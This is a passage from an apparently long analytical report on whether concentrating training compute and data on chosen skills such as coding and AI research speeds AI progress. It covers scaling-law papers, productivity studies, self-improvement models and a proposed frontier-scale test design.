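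Nobody knows *p* in advance, and a deployed system has no answer key for sorting the questions, as Emadi points out. But a system that can check its own answers doesn't need *p*. A coding assistant with good tests can keep writing programs until one passes. It makes an average of 1.25 attempts on questions like the easy one above and saves the rest for harder ones. Outside training, a system often can't check its answers to math questions this way, because the user who asks a new question doesn't have the answer.

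Without a reliable way to check answers, a model can get at least one of *k* attempts right far more often than it gives the user the right answer. GPQA-Diamond, a science test in Cheng and colleagues' study, has four options per question. Random guessing would give a user the right answer only a quarter of the time, but at least one of 16 guesses would be right on 99% of the questions. On that same measure, the original Qwen scored 91% and the mathematics-trained version scored 84%.

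Training for a better first answer may also leave less to gain from many attempts. On AIME 2024, mathematics training doubled Qwen's score on the first attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of two problems. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly improved the share of problems their larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts, and that more pretraining was often a better use of the compute. A developer who plans to sample many answers and can check them may therefore want less reinforcement learning than one who returns only the first.

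### Training a model for many attempts

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose the size of the model, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together. (This is a different paper from the 2025 study of knowledge and code, though it has the same lead author.) Their simpler formula adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

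Here *L* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while *G* and γ describe how extra attempts reduce it. Training compute is 6ND, and inference compute is 2Nk for each token position in the answer. The two have separate budgets, so a larger model gets both less training text and fewer attempts. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

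αA / N^α = βB / D^β + γG / k^γ

The Chinchilla condition is the same but lacks the last term, which represents the attempts lost by using a larger model. Because of that term, the best model is smaller and trained on more text.

Their second formula predicts accuracy directly and allows for questions of different difficulty. This matters because average accuracy alone isn't enough to predict the benefit of repeated attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a second attempt raises its success rate to 75%. If it always gets half of the questions right and never gets the others, a second attempt adds nothing.

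Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to 106 checkpoints of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. By both formulas, the best models were much smaller, and trained on far more text, than under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the formulas to 85 of the checkpoints and predicted the heavily trained ones, the first formula's average error was 2.8% and the second's was 8.4%. At equal training and inference budgets, the best small model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight test tasks. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on the three tasks they tried.

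On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the small model (37 million parameters) succeeded on 49.9% of questions and the larger one (455 million) on 27.3%. But the inference budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts per question and the larger one about two. If all questions were equally hard, the small model would be right about 2.5% of the time on a single attempt and the larger one about 13.5%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so both figures should be higher and the gap could be smaller. Even so, a developer who can't identify the right answer among the attempts has little reason to follow the recommendation.

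The models were also tiny, and in this comparison they were trained with about 20 million times less compute than frontier models. The direction of the result follows from how much compute each attempt uses and may well hold for larger models, but the recommended sizes are much less certain.

### Why the pretraining laws don't cover these gains

Qwen scored 14% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 33% afterwards, with the same number of parameters and the same pretraining text. The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas would give both versions the same loss, because neither includes reinforcement learning or the number of attempts. Someone arguing for concentrating resources can cite this gain in mathematics, but not those two studies.

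The newer experiments strengthen the case that developers can direct compute to a chosen skill after pretraining and improve it substantially, sometimes along a predictable curve. It is less clear whether the gain is worth the losses elsewhere, because the same training raised some other scores and lowered others, in a pattern that varied by model.

Pretraining still affects how much a developer gets from reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that a chess model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The researchers had to run 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning to measure the relationship, because they couldn't have worked it out from a pretraining curve alone.

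## From better skills to faster AI progress

Even if these methods make a model much better at coding, the case for concentration also requires that improvement to speed up later AI progress. "Faster progress" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

### A head start, a steeper trend and self-reinforcing research

At its most modest, faster AI progress means a head start. The developer reaches a given score earlier than it otherwise would, then progresses at the old rate. With a steeper trend, the rate rises and stays higher, so the lead keeps growing. In self-reinforcing research, each improvement helps researchers find the next one sooner, so the rate keeps rising.

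A scaling law has no time variable, so using one to predict how loss falls over time requires assumptions about how fast budgets grow and how fast researchers find better methods. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a law in which the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), where C is compute. Under this law, if a developer's spending stays constant and chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, the reducible loss falls by 5% a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, it falls by 22%. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute worth 2.8 times as much every year, it falls by 34%.

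At these growth rates, a compute-equivalent gain can be converted into a head start. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows 14-fold a year (5 × 2.8). In the 2025 experiments by Roberts and colleagues, extra code in the training text improved code prediction at least as much as using 1.7 times the compute, if their budgets followed the usual spacing. That gain equals a head start of about two and a half months. The rough ceiling of 4.2 times would give six and a half months. Both figures apply only to code.

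The developer can't repeat this gain every year, because code can't make up more than 100% of the text. If the loss on code follows a power law in the amount of code, raising code's share shifts the curve by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. To make the trend steeper, the developer would have to keep finding new gains of about the same size.

### What correcting the split between size and data was worth

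The change from Kaplan-style to Chinchilla-style training is a reallocation that the whole field adopted, and researchers have estimated its value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took the published Chinchilla loss formula as the truth. They then assumed that developers had previously followed the Kaplan rule, which they wrote as

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

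For any budget *C*, this gives a model size and an amount of text, and the Chinchilla formula gives the resulting loss. The formula also gives the smaller amount of compute that would have reached the same loss with the best split. Dividing *C* by that amount gives the compute-equivalent gain.

The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, and it grows with scale. They report that it stays below tenfold across much of the range in use, but by their formula it passes tenfold at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

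These figures are probably too high because the calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be wrong, and assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used. For Gopher's budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens of text. The real Gopher had less than half as many parameters and more than twice as much text, which is much closer to the best split. Recalculating the gain with the corrected constants and Gopher's real proportions changes it substantially.

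| Starting point | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Kaplan rule at Gopher's budget | 13 | 6.3 |
| Gopher as DeepMind trained it | 3.9 | 2.0 |

So for a real model near the top of the range at the time, the better split had about the same effect as doubling the compute. With compute growing 14-fold a year, that is a head start of roughly three months.

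The correction also makes the reducible loss fall faster as compute grows than it would under the Kaplan rule. Under that rule, the amount of text grows only as C^0.27, so a shortage of text eventually accounts for most of the reducible loss. With the original constants, the loss then falls with an exponent of about 0.076, compared with 0.154 for the best split. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls by 11% a year under the Kaplan rule and 22% with the best split.

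But this happens only because the rule's error grows with the budget, so a developer who has already corrected it has nothing more to gain. Giving a skill too little text does not create an error that grows in this way if the skill's share stays fixed, although Zhao and Ren's theorem implies that a fixed mixture can gradually get further from the best one.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency about 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. The change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction contributes about 16% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. When they varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total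 ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold.

They argue more broadly that rising compute, more than the passage of time, may explain much of the measured progress in algorithms. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so when budgets are rising, one invention can look like years of steady discovery. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. In their extrapolation, the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

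Anyone who claims that concentration has steepened the trend therefore has to name a baseline and account for the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues can't settle whether it has, because they ran no experiments on training data. They cite a gain of up to threefold from the literature, but call it highly uncertain and leave it out of their total.

### Diminishing returns on a fixed mixture

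*Meek Models* makes a different argument about compute. It compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each model. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms, but the leading developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. After *t* years, the gap between their losses is

A · C₀^(−α) · [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

where C₀ is the compute that both start with. The gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leading developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Both losses approach the same irreducible loss, so the leader eventually runs out of room to improve.

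Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson limit this result to models that learn to predict a fixed distribution of text. They are uncertain about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns. But changing the mixture may not avoid diminishing returns, because returns on a chosen skill can also diminish, as the ceilings in reinforcement learning show.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has moved closer to the best score overall. When the researchers grouped models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed constant or growing.

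*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress*, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, weakens the argument further, because the two developers don't benefit equally if larger budgets gain more from new algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the first paper's estimates as gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Putting those rates into the formula raises the peak gap from 0.20 to 0.36 and leaves a gap of 0.25 after ten years. Small models still catch up eventually, but much more slowly.

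### When the chosen skills are coding and AI research

Concentration has its best chance of speeding up AI progress if the chosen skills are coding and AI research, because researchers can then use the model to build its successor. How much this helps depends on the work that the model doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

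S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If half of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast.

The formula gives a reason not to concentrate too narrowly. If a developer has already made half of the work ten times faster, making that half a hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup from 1.8 to just under 2. Extending the tenfold improvement to 80% of the work would raise it to 3.6. Once a model is very good at writing code, improving its experimental design or error detection may speed up research more than improving its coding further.

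Real research doesn't follow the formula exactly. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers may run more of them, which makes the benefit larger than the formula suggests. But faster coding can also create extra work for someone else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where both effects are plausible. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a set of code changes proposed for a shared project.) The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

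Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Most of it came as developers gained experience with the tools. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the second wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

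The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests were no more likely to reverse earlier changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code accomplished, and developers chose when and how heavily to use AI. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, since it set no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI.

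*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows more clearly the gap between writing code and producing something useful. The study compared the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the increase was smaller for projects (50%) and releases (30%). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

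If AI made coding 2.8 times faster and changed nothing else, a 30% increase in releases would imply, under the bottleneck formula, that coding is about 36% of the work. This is a rough estimate because commits are an imperfect measure of coding speed. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between faster coding and the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that each is a poor substitute for the other.

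Researchers are also finding it harder to measure the effect with experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a new study of developers' speed but considers the results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably missed some of those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it used to. An earlier METR study found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19%.

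None of these studies measures AI research itself. The evidence from inside AI companies is more dramatic but weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold increase in their own productivity from using Claude, but consider this very likely an overestimate. They also report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research, particularly when an AI writes them. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models the company released in 2025.

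### Whether research can speed itself up

A large productivity gain isn't enough for self-reinforcing research, because new ideas also tend to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two effects in a condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed constant. It multiplies three quantities:

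(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale, the effect of algorithms on capabilities is about 6.5. The effect of capabilities on research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

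They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. If the AI of early 2025 gave no speed-up and the newer models give a fourfold one, each point multiplied speed by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold speed-up. If the fourfold speed-up applied to only half of the work, the overall speed-up would be only 1.6 times under the bottleneck formula, or about 3% per point.

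This calibration is very rough. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, so a point gained now may be worth more. They conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration but could in the near future.

In this model, a faster research team can also produce only a head start. Suppose better coding skills double research effort once and then stop improving, with no further feedback. With a return of 1, algorithms eventually become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, then improve at the old rate. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the lead is worth about seven and a half months. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in the AI model must increase research effort by a large enough amount.

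The case for concentration is stronger in a version of the model with two kinds of capability. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help researchers improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. In principle, a developer could therefore achieve accelerating improvement with an AI model that is excellent at AI research and ordinary at everything else. However, the resulting algorithms might not improve other skills if those skills lack good training data.

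A narrow model could also produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers cut the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. By the bottleneck formula, total efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8, and the other process now uses most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

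### Forethought's case and the replies to it

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI could do all AI research, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software would let the same chips run more of these researchers, or better ones, which would improve the software again. Progress would accelerate even without more hardware if each doubling of research effort more than doubled software efficiency.

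Forethought thinks this is likely because it estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, while the number of human researchers grows more slowly. The result depends on how one measures research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months, the return is 2 if effort doubles each year, but 1.26 if effort triples. Cunningham and colleagues estimate slower algorithmic progress, which brings the return down to 1, the level at which progress would continue at a constant rate.

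Forethought examines two obstacles: the limited compute available for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. It expects both to slow progress but thinks developers could work around them, since better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* makes this less convincing. If the most important algorithms help much only with large amounts of training compute, automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute may find good ideas that they can't yet use, or reject good ideas that look unimpressive in small experiments. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling and had little reason to look for others. Researchers who knew that compute was fixed might look for different algorithms.

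Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a different assumption in Forethought's type of model, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and tracks both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Improving efficiency alone eventually makes people the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

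In the model, the speedup from automation also depends heavily on whether progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. The bottleneck formula assumes that it can't, so automating half the tasks can at most double the speed of research. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI work on half the tasks would multiply research output by up to 5.9. With an elasticity of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the limit would be 2.5.

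Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. In METR's data, this length doubles every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, as well as any growth in compute or staff, so this result isn't quite a forecast. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

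Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This weakens the case for concentrating on AI research skills, because making a model able to do more research tasks mainly improves capability, which is less likely to be the limit. Concentration would help more if it let a small model do a large model's research with less compute, as Millidge's argument about curated text suggests. Each such saving would increase the number of automated researchers only once, so developers would have to keep finding new savings fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

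## How the claim could be tested at frontier scale

The largest runs in the 2025 study of knowledge and code by Roberts and colleagues used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 170,000 times less than a frontier run of 5 × 10^26. Over that range, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.7 from concentration would disappear if it shrank by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, and would reach 2.8 if it grew by 10% instead. To settle whether the gain holds at frontier scale, an experiment has to cover several of the orders of magnitude in between.

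### Three ways to spend the same compute

The test needs three sets of training runs, or arms, with equal compute. In the usual arm, the developer keeps its normal mixture of text. In the concentrated arm, it raises the share of text for chosen skills, for example by increasing code from 20% to 40% and shrinking everything else in proportion. In the random arm, it gives the same extra share to skills chosen at random from a list written beforehand.

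The random arm controls for other steps a developer tends to take when preparing a concentrated mixture, such as removing duplicates and discarding bad documents. If those steps improve every skill, coding will improve even if the extra code does nothing. The random arm gets the same steps without the extra code. Its skills should start with about the same share as the chosen ones and have as much distinct text, or differences in repetition could distort the comparison. A random draw could also pick a skill closely related to coding, such as formal logic, so it makes sense to try several draws at the smaller budgets.

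*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) provides a small precedent in fine-tuning on mathematics. The researchers repeated equal numbers of hard, easy or random training examples. Repeating random examples worked about as well as repeating none, repeating hard ones helped most, and repeating easy ones made the models worse. The gain from hard examples therefore didn't come from the extra training steps. But this experiment randomised examples within one subject, a much milder change than changing a whole skill's share of pretraining text.

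Because the best model size depends on both the skill and the mixture, the developer should re-optimise it in each arm. All three arms need the same rule for choosing the size, such as the lowest average loss under weights fixed in advance, and the same opportunity for tuning. Emadi distinguishes a controlled comparison, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, from a deployment comparison, in which each system gets its own tuning. Re-optimising the size makes this a deployment comparison, so it shows which arm a developer should prefer but not how much of the difference comes from the mixture alone. Extra runs at the smallest budget, with the same model size in every arm, would help isolate the mixture's effect and take little compute.

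### Measuring the gain

The main outcomes are the compute-equivalent gain on the target skills and the loss on every other domain. Benchmark scores are worth recording too, but they are harder to predict from small runs.

Measuring the advantage of concentration as a plain difference in loss would be misleading, because that difference can shrink with scale even when the advantage is constant. Suppose the reducible loss on code falls with compute C as C^(−0.155), the exponent in *Meek Models*, and concentration is always worth a doubling of compute. Concentration then cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale. But the reducible loss itself falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, so the difference in loss also falls by 30%.

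Emadi's formula for the interaction between two resources has the same problem. With *Q* as the outcome, it becomes

Δ = Q(concentrated, large) − Q(concentrated, small) − Q(usual, large) + Q(usual, small)

where "large" and "small" are compute budgets. If the reducible loss is 0.30 and 0.21 in the usual arm and 0.27 and 0.189 in the concentrated one, Δ is 0.009. If *Q* is the logarithm of the reducible loss, Δ is zero. Emadi warns that the result depends on the scale of the score, so the developer has to choose that scale before seeing the data.

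The compute-equivalent gain is easiest to measure by finding the smaller budget at which the concentrated arm matches the usual arm. Suppose the usual arm has a loss of 0.80 on code at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the concentrated arm has 0.82 at 5 × 10^24 and 0.78 at 5 × 10^25. The concentrated arm would reach 0.80 at about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of about 3. This requires only interpolation between two measured points, whereas estimating how much compute the usual arm would need to reach 0.78 requires extrapolation.

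Small random variations in loss produce much larger errors in the measured gain. With an exponent of 0.155, a chance variation of 1% in each arm's reducible loss produces an error of about 9% in the gain, and about 13% in the change in the gain between two budgets. A test with only one run per arm at each budget could therefore easily fail to detect a 10% decline in the gain.

A limited supply of text can also cause a false decline. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP uses about 1.3 trillion tokens and a run of 5 × 10^25 uses about 13 trillion. If 40% of the tokens are code, the smaller run needs 0.5 trillion tokens of code and the larger needs 5.2 trillion. A developer with a trillion distinct tokens of code would use about half of them once in the smaller run, but would repeat the full set about five times in the larger. Limiting the smaller run to 100 billion distinct tokens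 of code would make the number of repetitions the same. Comparing the smaller run with and without this limit would show whether the decline came from scale or from a shortage of distinct code.

### Predictions before the largest run

Emadi proposes five experiments on dividing resources, but none is about concentrating them on skills. The most relevant one would vary model size, training length and the use of inference compute together, fit a law on a restricted range, and test its predictions at scales left out of the fit. Emadi considers such a law more useful if it correctly ranks the available options beyond the fitted points.

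To test concentration, the developer could fit its formulas to runs at 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before starting the runs at 5 × 10^25, it would register predictions for the gain on the target skills, the loss in each other domain, and which arm would do best under the agreed weights. If each skill depends only on its own text, doubling code's share should be worth about a doubling of compute at every scale. The other skills, with three-quarters of their former text, should do about as well as they would with a quarter less compute. If thresholds like those Gu and colleagues found for biographies determine the gain instead, it should shrink as larger models cross them without the extra code.

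Two of Emadi's other four proposals would fill gaps in this design. One compares reused text, new text of the same kind and text with new information, which would show whether a gain came from the larger share of code or from fresh documents. The other tests an allocation under changes in demand, prices and the cost of failures, which here would mean ranking the arms again with different weights for the skills. The remaining two are about checking answers found by large searches and giving agents more steps, so they are better suited to testing concentration after pretraining.

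### What the test would cost

Running each arm once at each of the three budgets would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of a frontier run. The largest budget accounts for 90% of that, so extra runs at the smaller budgets would add relatively little compute.

| Design | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| One run per arm at each budget | 1.7 × 10^26 | 33% |
| Five model sizes per arm at the two smaller budgets, one at the largest | 2.3 × 10^26 | 47% |
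| The same, with two repeats of the best size at the smaller budgets | 2.7 × 10^26 | 53% |
| One size per arm, with two repeats at the largest budget only | 4.7 × 10^26 | 93% |
| Five model sizes per arm at every budget | 8.3 × 10^26 | 167% |

The third design looks like the best value, although it does not measure the noise at the largest budget and stops at a tenth of frontier scale.

Whether the test is worth its cost depends on the size of the gain. A gain of 1.5 would let a developer reach the same coding ability with a third less compute. If the losses in other abilities were acceptable, that saving would cover the cost of the cheapest test design in one frontier run. A gain of 1.1 would save only 9% of the compute.

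### Results for and against the claim

The invented results below show how the three arms could distinguish between explanations. A value of 0.9 in the last column of numbers means the other skills do as well as they would in the usual arm with 90% of the compute.

| Gain on coding at 5 × 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP | Gain on coding in the random arm | Other skills in the concentrated arm | Interpretation |
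|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Supports the claim |
| 1.8, 1.4, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | The benefit is probably gone at frontier scale |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Better preparation of the text explains the gain |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | The answer depends on how much the other skills matter |

The budgets in the first column are 5 × 10^23, 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25. An average over the other skills could hide serious damage to one of them, so the developer should report results for each domain and set a limit in advance on the damage to the worst-affected one.

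If the skills given extra text in the random arm improve as much as coding does in the concentrated arm, extra text probably helps whichever skill receives it. That wouldn't count against favouring code, but the reason to favour it would be its value rather than anything unusual about how it scales.

### Recording what a result includes

A gain of 1.8 would mean little if the developer had used more resources to find the mixture than the mixture saved. Emadi's reporting record, the "resource envelope", is meant to show when a reported gain leaves out resources like these. Its nine fields are the task and outcome, development, run-time allowance, run-time consumption, information access, mechanism, selection and stopping, accounting boundary, and comparison protocol. Developers mark quantities they don't have as unknown and those they deliberately left out as excluded, and state how each omission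 affects the comparison.

For a test of concentration, the development field would list the sources of the text, the tools used to select it and any mixtures the developer tried and discarded. The information field would record whether benchmark questions influenced the selection. The protocol would state how much tuning each arm is allowed and how many times it is repeated. Emadi acknowledges that the burden of keeping such a record also needs testing.

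Emadi also gives a simple check for missing costs. If system A appears to save *S* compared with system B, and their omitted costs are u_A and u_B, then A remains no more expensive as long as

u_A − u_B ≤ S

Suppose the concentrated arm has a gain of 1.2 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It can then match the usual arm with about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, saving about 8 × 10^24. If the search for the mixture used 10^25 FLOP more than the usual arm's preparation, that exceeds the saving from a single run. The developer could still benefit by reusing the mixture in later runs, if it keeps working.

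### Branching from a late checkpoint

A developer could test the claim much nearer the frontier by taking a checkpoint from late in a normal run and continuing training on three different mixtures. If the branches start after 90% of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, each uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The branch with the usual mixture is already part of the planned run, so the other two add 10^26 FLOP, or a fifth of the run's compute. Starting from the same checkpoint also removes much of the random variation between runs.

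The main drawback is that the change is small. Doubling code from 20% to 40% in the last tenth of training raises its share of the whole run only to 22%, and even a branch of pure code would raise it only to 28%. The developer also can't re-optimise model size, and text at the end of training may have an unusually large effect. Meta's late training on mathematics problems was close to this design, but it had no random branch.

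The closest published work with figures for prediction is *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a reinforcement learning study that compares separate training runs started from the same base model. It uses one existing checkpoint to predict which held-out problems a run from another family would improve. Agreement was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the base model alone.

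Some of that agreement came from shared noise. A gain is the final score minus the starting score, so an error in the starting score affects both gains if they are calculated from the same samples. With separate samples, the figures fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best base-model signal. These figures measure agreement about individual problems, not the error in the predicted size of a gain.

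Because independent runs can improve many of the same problems, a developer who sees coding improve in a code-heavy branch can't assume that the code was responsible. The developer needs the usual and random branches to estimate how much coding would have improved anyway.

### Ladders of small models

A model ladder is a set of small models trained in the same way as a planned large one and used to predict its results. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues built one from 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla amount of text. The ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, under 1% of the compute for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

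A two-step method first predicted the loss on each task's correct answers from model size and training tokens, using the same form as the Chinchilla law, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, the predictions for both target models were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy in a single step from size and tokens gave an average error of more than 30 points.

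The largest small run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so predicting the larger target meant extrapolating roughly 200-fold in compute. A frontier run would use nearly 1,300 times as much compute as that target. If a ladder of small runs again used about 1% of the compute of the run it predicts, a separate ladder for each arm would take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, far less than the full test.

But an error of 4 points could be larger than the difference between two mixtures. It would matter less if it were similar for every mixture, but Bhagia and colleagues used only one, so their results can't show whether it would be. All their tasks were multiple-choice, and none was dedicated to writing code. They left out two tasks as too noisy, and found that tasks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints were harder to predict. A ladder is best for screening mixtures before a larger test, but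 it could reject a good one if the small models fall below a threshold that the large model would cross.

### When a developer changes its mixture

Developers already change their training mixtures between models, and each change is a natural experiment that takes almost no extra resources to study. But the architecture, compute and tuning usually change at the same time, which makes the effect of the mixture hard to isolate.

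OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, shows what such evidence might look like. In it, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of internal code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing new results in mathematics. These losses measure something close to a target skill at frontier scale. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from concentrating on code without the training mixtures, the compute and comparable losses on other text. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

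The irreducible loss is also unknown. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 21% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss were 0.2, and 48% if it were 0.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Toby Ord's further worry that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

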